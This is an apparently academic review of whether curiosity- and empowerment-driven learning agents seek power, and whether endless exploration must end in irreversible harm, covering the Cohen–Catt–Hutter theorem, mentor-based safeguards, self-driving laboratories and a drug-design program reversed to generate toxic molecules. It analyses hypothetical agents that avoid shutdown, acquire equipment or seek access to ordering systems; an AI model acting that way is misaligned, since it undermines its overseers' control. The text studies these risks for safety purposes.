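where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $p(a)$ is any way of choosing actions. If chance plays no part, this is simply the logarithm of the number of different outcomes that the agent can bring about.

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes maximizing empowerment as seeking the state where the agent has the most control over its environment. Suppose a laboratory robot controls a pump with eight settings, each of which produces a different colour. Its empowerment is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. A second pump with eight visibly different settings would raise the number of outcomes to 64 and the empowerment to 6 bits. Empowerment would fall to zero if the detector broke and every colour looked the same, or if someone cut the power. To maximize empowerment, the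 robot should therefore acquire more equipment, keep its detector working and avoid shutdown.

An agent that seeks empowerment has control itself as its goal. The case for expecting it to pursue power therefore doesn't depend on the usual claim, which Thorstad disputes, that an agent with some other aim will pursue power because power would help it achieve that aim.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested such agents in a world of blocks inspired by the computer game Minecraft. In one experiment, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of its world, and going next to the lava would kill it. For each possible move, the program estimated how many places the agent could reach over the next 15 steps, then chose the move that left the most. Within 50 moves, the agent typically took a block from a safe distance,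 laid it over the stream and crossed. There was no penalty for dying, and the agent did not plan the whole bridge in advance. Picking up the block increased the number of places it could reach, and so did putting it down over the lava.

How the agents changed their world depended on what their bodies could do. Over 1,000 moves, an agent that could climb built staircases, while one that could fly removed the blocks in its way. An agent that could do neither usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't get out of any hole it dug. The climber and the flyer each produced a world that suited its own body better than the other's. An empowerment-seeker may therefore reduce someone else's control without any hostile aim, by rearranging their shared surroundings to suit itself.

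Until recently, such experiments used very small worlds in which the agent already knew the effects of its actions. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to learn those effects in Crafter, a game about gathering materials, making tools and fighting off monsters. One part of the program learned a range of skills, and another learned to reach situations from which many skills would work. After a billion steps of play, the agents regularly completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without outside rewards. They gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table, made tools and learned to dodge or kill zombies. One agent built a shelter from plants and crafting tables early in its training. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

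Ji and colleagues measured control only over the agent's inventory. They left out health because including it would also have rewarded skills that made the agent ill. An agent that seeks many ways to change its inventory will naturally collect things, so the gathering is less surprising than it sounds. Survival is stronger evidence, because the agents learned it even though the measure didn't include it.

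In another test, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a football, and its behavior depended on what the designers counted as control. When the measure of control covered all of the robot's joints as well as the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. It went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions when the measure covered only the ball's position.

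It is less clear how far this evidence applies to curious agents, because empowerment isn't curiosity. Salge and colleagues (2013) say that empowerment is not designed for exploration, and that an agent with high empowerment is satisfied even if it knows little about its surroundings. In the three-room world, an empowerment-seeking agent that counted the places it could reach in one more move would count four from any room and one from beyond the exit. It would therefore never leave, but it would also have no reason to visit B or C. A knowledge-seeking agent would not have this reason to stay once it had learned everything about the three rooms.

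Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that curiosity and power-seeking are closely connected. They study Self-AIXI, a version of Hutter's ideal agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They show that one term in its objective, which pushes its behaviour towards the best possible policy, can be interpreted as a form of empowerment. They conclude that an agent can seek power directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, as well as to secure future reward. For example, suppose two regions give the same immediate reward, but the agent has many possible actions and partial knowledge in the first, and few actions and less information in the second. An agent that cares only about immediate reward is indifferent between them, but an empowerment-seeker prefers the first.

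The paper reports no experiments, and its argument doesn't show that curiosity alone leads to power-seeking. Self-AIXI also maximizes an external reward, so it has a goal. In the example, the agent prefers a region that offers more control, which an empowerment-seeker values by definition. A purely curious agent might prefer a region where it had little control but much to learn.

### What weakens the pressure

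The most general reply is that an agent values survival only as far ahead as it looks. A program that chooses each experiment for the immediate information it provides doesn't consider being shut down later. But looking further ahead isn't always more dangerous. In one version of the four-room experiment, moves in one room had random results. Agents that valued unpredictable outcomes tended to linger there, but the more far-sighted ones stayed less because they couldn't reliably reach food. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) also notes that empowerment over a short period generally leads to different actions from empowerment over a long one. A laboratory agent that looked an hour ahead might use up all its solvent, while one that looked a year ahead would save some and might also try to control the supply.

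Dividing an agent's activity into separate episodes can also weaken the pressure to survive. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes game-playing agents rewarded only for curiosity. The experimenters removed the signal that marks the end of a game because it can reveal information about the true reward. Death then became "just another transition to the agent", which it avoided only if what followed was boring. Similarly, a laboratory program that expected to restart the next morning with its memory intact would lose little from an overnight shutdown, but a permanent shutdown would deprive it of everything it might have discovered later. If its reward stopped counting at the end of each day, it would have almost no reason to prevent a shutdown just before then.

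How the end of an episode affects an agent also depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. An agent that receives negative rewards will try to end the episode as quickly as possible. If a designer penalized a curious program for every experiment, and the penalties were larger than its rewards, the program could have a reason to shut itself down.

If a curious agent has a finite number of things to learn, its reason to survive is temporary, as in the three-room world. Salge and colleagues (2014) note that drives based on learning, unlike empowerment, offer no incentive once there is nothing new to experience. This is more reassuring for a simulation with a few hundred states than for a chemistry laboratory, where the supply of new mixtures could outlast any research project. A small supply may also create a different problem, because an agent that has tried every reagent on its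 shelf can get more reward only by obtaining new ones. A far-sighted agent would therefore have a reason to seek access to the ordering system.

Random sampling creates no pressure to survive or acquire resources, because it doesn't choose actions for their consequences. In the three-room world, a random sampler leaves on one move in four, as often as the variety-seeker that looks only one step ahead. It has no reason to prevent shutdown, but also none to avoid accidents.

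Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe another way to remove the drive to survive, although they wanted to keep it. Instead of rewarding variety itself, a designer can reward the agent for staying close to a default policy, such as choosing among its available actions with equal probability. The reward for each choice is then

$$H(A \mid s) - \log |\mathcal{A}(s)|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ is the number of available actions. An agent choosing evenly among four options earns $2 - 2 = 0$ bits, and a dead agent with one option earns $0 - 0 = 0$. Death no longer costs anything, so the agent behaves like a random walker however far ahead it looks. The agents' will to live therefore came from a reward for having more options. Removing that reward also removes the interesting behaviour, so it is not an easy repair for an agent that people want to do skilled research.

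Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that the maximum occupancy experiments treat death as a state with no variety. When a real animal dies, its body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which raises the entropy of the whole system. If an agent valued entropy wherever it occurred, Kiefer argues, death "ought to be *attractive*". The simulated agents avoid it because their designers drew a boundary between agent and environment in advance and gave the agent a set of actions that it loses when it dies. In Kiefer's view, this boundary acts as a hidden constraint in favour of survival, and the agents' lifelike behaviour depends on it.

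Kiefer is right that these experiments don't show survival emerging from variety alone. But the boundary is a more reasonable assumption for a laboratory robot than for an animal. When people switch off a robot, it stops acting and observing, so a reward based on its own future actions or discoveries falls to zero. Most of the maximum occupancy experiments used a reward of this kind, with $\beta$ set to zero. Without the boundary, an agent that valued variety anywhere in the building might not resist shutdown, but it might have a reason to start a fire, because a burning laboratory can pass through far more states than a tidy one.

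Whether an agent seeks survival and resources may depend more on how far ahead it plans and what it can act on than on whether its reward is novelty. Suppose one chemistry program looks for novelty and another looks for the strongest binder. Both choose one experiment at a time from a fixed rack of reagents, so neither has much reason to prevent a shutdown or any means of doing so. If their designers let them plan a year ahead, order supplies and control their own power, both will have a reason to stay on and the means to do so.

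## Whether exploration must eventually cause irreversible harm

A program that never resists being switched off can still burn down the laboratory by trying something new, and the longer it explores, the more chances it has to do so. A theorem from 2020 makes this worry precise for agents that are guaranteed to eventually find the best way to behave.

### When every mistake can be undone

Learning by trial and error works well where failures do little harm. A program that plays a video game can try every move in every situation, lose a thousand times and start again. Many mathematical guarantees for such learners assume that the world is ergodic, meaning the learner can get from any state to any other by choosing suitable actions. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe such a world as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".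 An algorithm can then explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited. Real equipment seldom satisfies this assumption. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) find in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that errors are recoverable. Some methods periodically return the learner to a starting point. Others judge the learner only against the best it could do from its current position. By that standard, an agent trapped in a pit counts as performing perfectly, because nothing it could do there would be any better.

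Theorists have a good reason for making the assumption. Suppose an agent has two unmarked buttons. One brings high reward forever, the other low reward forever, and the agent can't reverse its choice. Even a very clever agent can't tell them apart. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and it means that no learner can guarantee good results without an extra assumption or outside help.

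### The theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the assumption and asked what would happen to a very good learner. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect in the environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate,

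$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big] = 0$$

with probability 1. In other words, whatever world it finds itself in, it eventually acts as well as possible from where it stands. An agent in a pit passes this test too.

The theorem is that, for any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. An event is accessible if some recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability $\varepsilon$. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count the second outcome as incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it could no longer come to harm.

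The proof rests on the "try everything" lemma. Suppose a laboratory agent often has two unlabelled reagents within reach, but after mixing them nine times with dull results, it never mixes them again. Now imagine a second world exactly like this one, except that the tenth mixing would bring perfect rewards forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both worlds, so in the second world it would also keep passing up the tenth mixing and never come close to acting as well as possible. But the agent is guaranteed to come close in every world that a program could simulate, including that one, so it must mix the reagents a tenth time. If nothing special happens, the same argument applies to an eleventh mixing, and so on, so the agent mixes them infinitely often. The lemma applies equally to any other computable plan of finite length, in any recognizable situation that keeps coming back.

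This reasoning assumes that the real world contains no heaven, meaning no way of getting near-perfect rewards forever. An agent that already had such rewards could ignore the imaginary world, because that world would offer it almost nothing more. The assumption still allows occasional perfect rewards. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far try everything whether or not a heaven exists.

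The rest of the proof is short. If a plan causes a disaster with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, and the agent carries it out $N$ separate times, the chance that no disaster has happened is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N},$$

which falls to zero as $N$ grows. Cohen and colleagues prove almost the same result for agents that only have to act optimally on average over time. In that case it covers disasters that the agent has regular opportunities to cause.

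### How small risks add up

Suppose each experiment with an unfamiliar reagent has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory. After 1,000 experiments, the chance that a disaster has happened is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%,$$

and after 10,000 it is over 99.99 per cent. A clean record says little about such a risk. A laboratory with this risk gets through 1,000 experiments unharmed more than a third of the time, and it would need about 3,000 without an accident before it could be 95 per cent confident that the true risk was below 0.1 per cent.

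The result is very different if the agent explores less and less often. The table compares an agent that tries an unfamiliar reagent every day with agents that do so on day $n$ with probability $1/n$ or $1/n^2$. The risk per experiment is 0.1 per cent for all three agents.

| Chance of exploring on day $n$ | Expected experiments in 10,000 days | Chance of disaster in 10,000 days | Chance of disaster ever |
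|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | over 99.99% | 100% |
| $1/n$ | about 10 | about 1% | 100% |
| $1/n^2$ | about 1.6 | 0.16% | 0.16% |

Disaster is certain in the long run only if the daily risks add up to infinity. The sum of $1/n$ is infinite, but it grows so slowly that the second agent would take more than $10^{300}$ days to reach a 50% chance of disaster. The sum of $1/n^2$ is finite, so the third agent will probably never cause a disaster, but it will also only ever run one or two experiments. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent because it isn't guaranteed to find the best way to behave.

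Exploration can continue without making irreversible harm inevitable if the risk falls quickly enough. If a laboratory learned enough from each experiment to halve the risk of the next, starting from 0.1 per cent, the total risk would stay below 0.2 per cent however many experiments it ran. Whether this is realistic depends on what the experiments reveal. A chemist who tries one solvent after another may learn what makes solvents flammable, but would not learn in time that one of them is a poison that takes years to act.

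### What the theorem covers and what it leaves out

The proof holds even if the event does not harm the agent. The event could be the release of a toxic vapour into the street, or the deaths of people who had nothing to do with the experiment. In such cases, a safety engineer wants the alternative, which is that the event becomes inaccessible. Locking poisons in a cabinet incapacitates the agent in the theorem's sense, but the agent can still do useful work without them.

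The agents in the theorem maximize reward and explore in order to get more of it. Cohen and colleagues discuss three. The Thompson sampling agent repeatedly picks a theory at random, weighted by how probable each one seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. BayesExp and Inq interrupt their pursuit of reward to explore as a knowledge-seeking agent would. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which introduced Inq, describes an agent that "gets distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness".

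So the theorem gives no reason to single out agents without goals. It would apply to a search for the strongest binder to a protein if that search were guaranteed to succeed in any possible world. It would also apply to a novelty search with the same guarantee, since a novelty score can serve as the reward. In practice, the novelty search will probably run a larger number of risky experiments, because it has no natural stopping point.

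The theorem is also about infinite time, so it sets no date by which the disaster must happen, as the agent in the second row of the table shows. No one could build the agents it describes, since *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no asymptotically optimal agent can be computable. Every real program falls short of the guarantee somewhere, and the theorem applies to it only as a warning about what happens as it comes closer.

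Another way out is to give up the guarantee on purpose. AIXI, Hutter's idealized reward-seeker, is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example of how it can stop exploring. A familiar reaction gives a reward of 1/2 every day. A second reaction gives nothing until some unknown day, after which it gives 1 every day, but there is an even chance that it will never work at all. The agent values each day's reward nine-tenths as much as the previous day's. On the first day, it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the second reaction already works, so trying it is worth at least

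$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

where 0.45 is the value of wasting one day and then going back to the familiar reaction. That is better than 0.5, so the agent experiments. If an attempt on day 100 fails, however, the chance that the second reaction will never work has risen to about 99 per cent, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent then sticks to the familiar reaction for good. It may miss something valuable, but Cohen and colleagues think its behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop.

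How much such an agent explores depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct a bad prior, so the bias lasts indefinitely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a "dogmatic" prior that can keep an agent from exploring at all while its expected reward stays above a threshold. Such an agent is cautious only because it happens to have this prior, and a different one might make it reckless.

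Cohen defended a blunter position in the discussion of a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. His advice on exploration was "Don't do it", and he suggested having a person or some other trusted entity do it instead. A reader objected that the theorem concerns agents that must perform well in any possible universe, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without exhaustive testing. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure it won't happen, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. He gave slowing down some areas of science as an example of the safe choice.

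The objection seems right about the theorem. Its proof relies on imaginary worlds in which mixing the same two reagents a tenth time leads to the best possible outcome, a possibility no sensible chemist would bother to test. But ordinary research has its own reasons for taking repeated risks, and those risks add up in the same way whatever the reason. Prior knowledge lets a laboratory skip dangerous or pointless experiments, but it helps least with unfamiliar materials, which a novelty score favours.

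### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor whenever it needs to explore. The mentor may be a person or a program that people already trust. Before each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's habits by deferring for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Otherwise, it takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

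Mentee provably comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. That probability falls because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits how much it can learn. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would eventually exceed that limit. The proofs require a limit on how far ahead Mentee values rewards.

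In a test, the three exploring agents and Mentee each moved around a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with 75 per cent probability. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 on every later step. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the three exploring agents, which all explored until they entered traps. It also did better than the mentor, to which it deferred on only about 7 per cent of steps.

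The test favoured Mentee because its mentor had a map of the traps, and no human mentor has such a map for unexplored chemistry. Mentee's guarantee also covers only exploration, which is as safe as the mentor. When it isn't exploring, Mentee may still destroy itself if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues argue for having the mentor act rather than veto the agent's plans, because a person may fail to recognize a long and complicated sequence of actions as dangerous but is unlikely to stumble into it.

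Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to close the gap with an agent that assumes the worst. It collects its most probable theories until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, such as 99 per cent, and judges each plan by the theory in which the plan goes worst. If some other policy looks much better than its own worst case, it may defer to a mentor. They prove that, if an event $E$ has never happened before, the probability that the agent will ever cause it without the mentor is at most

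$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a world like the real one except that all rewards vanish once $E$ happens, and $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability the agent initially assigned to this world. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a thousand and $\beta$ is 99.999 per cent, the bound is 1 per cent. The proof mirrors the one for the curious agents, with an imaginary hell in place of the imaginary heaven. Until $E$ happens, the agent can't rule out the hell, so it avoids $E$.

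The result is attractive for unfamiliar dangers because designers don't have to describe $E$ in advance, or even know that it is possible. But a scientific discovery is also an event that has never happened before, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented harm would leave most new chemistry to its mentor. It would also need an impractical amount of computation for all but very simple sets of theories.

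Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can do better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues goes further and gives an algorithm that gets nearly as much reward as the mentor in a world with irreversible mistakes and no resets. It asks for help when its situation is too different from any in which the mentor has shown it what to do.

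With $n$ features to describe each situation, the number of questions to the mentor over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, this allows 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps with one feature. With ten features it allows about 6,600, so the mentor might have to supervise two-thirds of the experiments. The algorithm also assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. The researchers point out that this depends on how similarity is measured. Methanol and ethanol are both clear, flammable alcohols with simple formulas, but a small drink of methanol can blind someone.

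### Finding good results without testing terrible ones

A mentor's time is scarce, and a search that explores only what the mentor would try loses much of the benefit of automated discovery. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a more ambitious aim, which they call "selective discovery". The search should find desirable candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, and researchers should know what resources this requires for a given level of confidence.

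They propose two ways to measure progress. In the simpler one, a novelty search has to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that makes the robot hit a wall. The other uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the possibilities into categories and keeps the best candidate in each. Given a list of wanted categories and a list of forbidden ones, the search would have to find excellent candidates for the wanted categories without finding any for the forbidden ones, perhaps by using information about how the categories are related. The second test would address hazardous findings as well as accidents, but only those that people had thought to list, and the argument from unpredictability is about dangers that nobody foresees.

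A common way to explore safely is to start from something known to be safe and move outwards in small steps. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) begins with a set of safe states and assumes that safety changes gradually between neighbouring ones. It infers which neighbours are safe from measurements of the states it has visited, and visits only those. A chemist does much the same when raising the temperature of a reaction two degrees at a time and watching the pressure.

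In the 2026 version of their paper, Sheth and colleagues suggest adapting this to open-ended systems by keeping exploration within a fixed distance of known safe behaviour. They also suggest a budget that limits how much each product may differ from the one before. They offer both as directions for research. The budget would slow a search without limiting where it ends up, since many small steps can lead as far as one large one. Limiting the distance from a fixed starting point does restrict where the search can end up, but it also rules out every discovery that lies further away.

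Moldovan and Abbeel call exploration safe if an agent recalled at an unpredictable moment can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. Their definition requires a single return plan that works despite the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent might cause a spill that only an acid or only a base would neutralize, but it doesn't know which, and the wrong choice would make the spill worse. A remedy exists in either case, but the agent has no plan it can rely on, so it shouldn't risk the spill.

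Checking this condition exactly can take an impractical amount of computation, so the method uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly but that also excludes some safe plans. In experiments, including one on exploring Martian terrain, the method explored better than ordinary methods because a robot that gets stuck can't explore any further. It works with most algorithms that reward exploration, so a designer could add it to a curious agent without changing what the agent is curious about. However, the method only requires the physical state to be reversible, so an agent could still publish instructions for making nerve gas and then return to its starting point.

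### Automated laboratories in 2026

Researchers have begun to apply these methods in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that SafeOpt, a well-known safe-exploration method, needs a starting point known to be safe and a model of the constraints. But laboratories often learn what is feasible only by trying to prepare a sample and failing. The Anubis method therefore learns the limits of feasibility as it goes. Another method, Dual-GP, checks the raw data in real time and lets people step in when results are unexpected.

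If a detector breaks and a measurement is missing, the software may record the recipe as impossible and avoid a good region of the search space. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because a program that recorded a near-accident as an ordinary success would move closer to dangerous conditions next time.

Most failures so far seem to be minor. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) reports that the most frequent ones involve broken constraints and poor models of what is feasible, as when mixtures separate, gels set too early or dispensers clog. These failures are recoverable, since people can, for example, clean a dispenser. The paper also warns that instruments drift and reagents age, which can change the constraints during an experiment. A recipe that was safe in March may not be safe in June, and a method that relies on its old list of safe recipes would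 not detect the change. The paper lists safe exploration under changing constraints as an open challenge.

How the software weighs risk matters as much as how well it estimates it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula for choosing the next experiment $a$, which in words is

$$\text{usefulness} + \eta \times \text{information} - \lambda \times \text{cost} - \kappa \times \text{risk}.$$

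The weights $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ set how much each part counts. Suppose a program scores experiments only on information and risk, with a disaster counted as a loss of 100 bits. One experiment should yield 0.9 bits and has a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, so it scores $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. A harmless alternative should yield 0.7 bits. The program picks the risky experiment, and if it faces the same choice 1,000 times, it will probably destroy the laboratory. Each decision looks worthwhile because the formula scores one experiment at a time. Either a limit on the total risk over the life of the laboratory or a much larger $\kappa$ would prevent this.

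Another safeguard is to separate the program that proposes experiments from the one that permits them. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a gate, Safe-SDL, that checks each action before the equipment performs it and then monitors the experiment. If a step takes too long, the measurements deteriorate or the safety margin becomes too small, the gate is meant to block further actions and begin a planned shutdown. The gate would work the same way whether the program was searching for novelty or for a strong binder. Its designers have not yet finished validating its safety on real hardware.

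Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to bringing up children. Parents can't prevent a child from exploring, so they arrange its surroundings to make most mistakes recoverable: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." A laboratory can do something similar by working with a few drops of each reagent behind a blast shield. Many accidents that would have been disasters then only break glassware, so the agent can run thousands of experiments. This works much less well for hazardous findings, because a sealed chamber that holds a poisonous vapour can't contain the recipe once someone has read the results.

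## Which kind of search turns up more dangerous discoveries

Either undirected exploration or goal-directed optimization can be more likely to turn up something dangerous, depending on how rare the hazards are, how different they look from everything else, and how close they lie to the target. A toy model with invented numbers shows how much each factor matters.

### A model with 5,000 tests

Suppose a laboratory can test 5,000 candidates from an enormous collection. The candidates show 1,000 kinds of behaviour. Two of those kinds (0.2 per cent) are hazardous, but only 1 candidate in 10,000 (0.01 per cent) shows either of them.

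A program that picks candidates at random meets at least one hazard with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9999^{5000} \approx 39\%.$$

A novelty-seeking program earns little for repeating a familiar behaviour, so it spreads its tests across the different kinds. Suppose it reaches 800 of the 1,000 kinds, and each kind is equally likely to be among them. Its chance of meeting at least one hazardous kind is

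$$1 - \frac{200}{1000} \times \frac{199}{999} \approx 96\%.$$

If a search for variety divides its tests evenly among the kinds it reaches, about ten of its 5,000 candidates will be hazardous on average. Random sampling would test an average of 0.5 hazardous candidates, so the search for variety tests 20 times as many.

The number of hazards an optimizer finds depends on its target. Suppose it runs all 5,000 of its tests on candidates near the target. If none of those candidates are hazardous, it finds no hazards. If 1 per cent are, it finds about 50.

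| Search | Chance of meeting a hazard | Hazardous candidates, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 39% | 0.5 |
| Novelty-seeking | 96% | 10 |
| Optimization, target far from hazards | 0% | 0 |
| Optimization, 1% of target region hazardous | almost 100% | 50 |

The optimizer is more likely than the novelty-seeker to find at least one hazard if more than about 1 in 1,550 candidates in its target region are hazardous. It also finds more hazards on average if more than 1 in 500 are hazardous.

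If people chose their targets without regard to hazards, optimization would be no worse than random sampling on average. Suppose each project tests 5,000 candidates, and 1 target in 100 lies in a region where 1 per cent of candidates are hazardous, while the other 99 lie nowhere near a hazard. One project in 100 would then find 50 hazardous candidates and the rest would find none, for an average of 0.5 per project, the same as with random sampling. In practice, people don't choose targets this way. Medicines and poisons both have to affect the body strongly, so a drug company's targets probably lie closer to hazards than a paint company's do.

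The novelty-seeker's figure of 96 per cent also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the two hazardous kinds are not among the hardest to reach. If they are, both may be among the 200 that the program misses. The second is that the program can distinguish hazardous behaviour from other behaviour. If it records only the colour of each product, and poisons come in the same colours as everything else, looking for new colours won't lead it to poisons any faster, and its chance of finding one falls back to about 39 per cent.

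### A curious robot in Glasgow

The best laboratory evidence on how much more a curiosity-driven search finds comes from a chemistry robot at the University of Glasgow. In *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior*, Grizou, Points and colleagues (2020) describe how the robot mixed four oils in varying proportions, put droplets of the mixture in a dish of soapy water and filmed them for 90 seconds. Such droplets can move, divide and merge, and chemists study them as simple models of early cells. The researchers had the robot record how fast the droplets moved and how often they divided.

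The robot's search had no overall target. Before each experiment, its algorithm chose a random combination of speed and division as a temporary target, rather than using a novelty score. It then used all its earlier results to estimate which recipe was most likely to produce that combination, tried the recipe and recorded the result. Grizou and colleagues compare this to learning golf without a teacher, where a beginner learns more by aiming at a different spot with each shot than by swinging at random, even if some of the spots are out of reach.

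The researchers ran the curious algorithm and a random search three times each, with a budget of 1,000 experiments per run. With the room at 27 degrees, the curious algorithm covered 73.4 per cent of the observable range of behaviour on average, while random search covered 22.5 per cent. The curious algorithm produced more variety in 128 experiments than random search did in 1,000. Although speed was not a goal, it also found 395 recipes that made droplets move faster than 3 millimetres per second, while random search found about 29.

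The abstract describes the gain in variety as an order of magnitude, but the measured difference in coverage was 3.3-fold. The 14-fold gain in fast droplets fits that description better. The advantage was smaller in a cooler room, where the curious algorithm found 93 fast recipes and random search found 19. With only three runs of each, that difference was not statistically significant.

These results make the toy model's assumptions look reasonable. In the model, a program that reached 73.4 per cent of the 1,000 kinds would have a 93 per cent chance of meeting a hazardous one, compared with 40 per cent for a program that reached 22.5 per cent. The 14-fold gain in fast droplets is also fairly close to the model's 20-fold gain in hazards. But the robot had only four oils to work with and found nothing dangerous. The experiment is evidence that a curious search reaches rare behaviour sooner,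 but it doesn't show how often rare behaviour is harmful.

The robot's results show how much a search's discoveries depend on what people choose to measure. It found so many fast droplets because speed was one of its two measurements, and it tried to cover the whole range. If one of the measurements had been toxicity, the same algorithm would have tried to make very toxic mixtures as well as harmless ones, even if nobody had asked for a poison.

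### Reversing a toxicity penalty

Software that designs drugs usually rewards a molecule for acting on the intended target and penalizes it for being toxic. When a team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed the penalty into a reward, the program generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be toxic in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The company presented the result at a Swiss conference on science and arms control in 2021, and the team published it in 2022 (summarized in Stańczak and Niazi, 2026, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*). Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the team withheld the operational details.

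Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before" (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*). The team kept the same search method and most of the knowledge in the program. In the toy model's terms, they moved the target region from a place with few hazards to one made up almost entirely of hazards.

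No one knows how many of the molecules would be poisonous. A search that maximizes predicted toxicity tends to pick molecules whose toxicity is overestimated, so some of the highest scorers may be harmless. Stańczak and Niazi conclude that the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many candidates it then produces, but not how toxic the candidates are. They think the danger lies in how easy the redirection is.

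Others thought the alarm excessive. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", since the world already has enough of them. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, who organized the Swiss conference, took a middle position. Their paper, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), calls the demonstration a wake-up call but points out that an attacker would find it easier to use a known agent than to develop a new one. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers new agents, because it bans developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons of any kind. Brackmann and colleagues recall earlier fears that 3D printing would help people make weapons despite export controls, but those fears have not so far come true.

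These replies reduce the estimated harm from a list of molecules, but they would reduce it equally if an undirected search had produced the list. Comparing the two kinds of search requires knowing how many hazards each produces for the same effort. The reversed search produced very toxic molecules in bulk and sorted them. A search for varied molecules that didn't measure toxicity would probably have generated some very toxic ones too, but they would have been scattered, unlabeled, among many thousands of harmless ones.

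Researchers have since looked for ways to prevent this kind of misuse. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) describe a chain of barriers between a harmful intention and a harmful result. After designing a molecule, an attacker still has to obtain materials, then make, test and deploy the substance. A generative program helps mainly with the design, which is the step Campbell and colleagues concentrate on. They focus on individuals and small groups because a government could probably collect its own data and build its own models.

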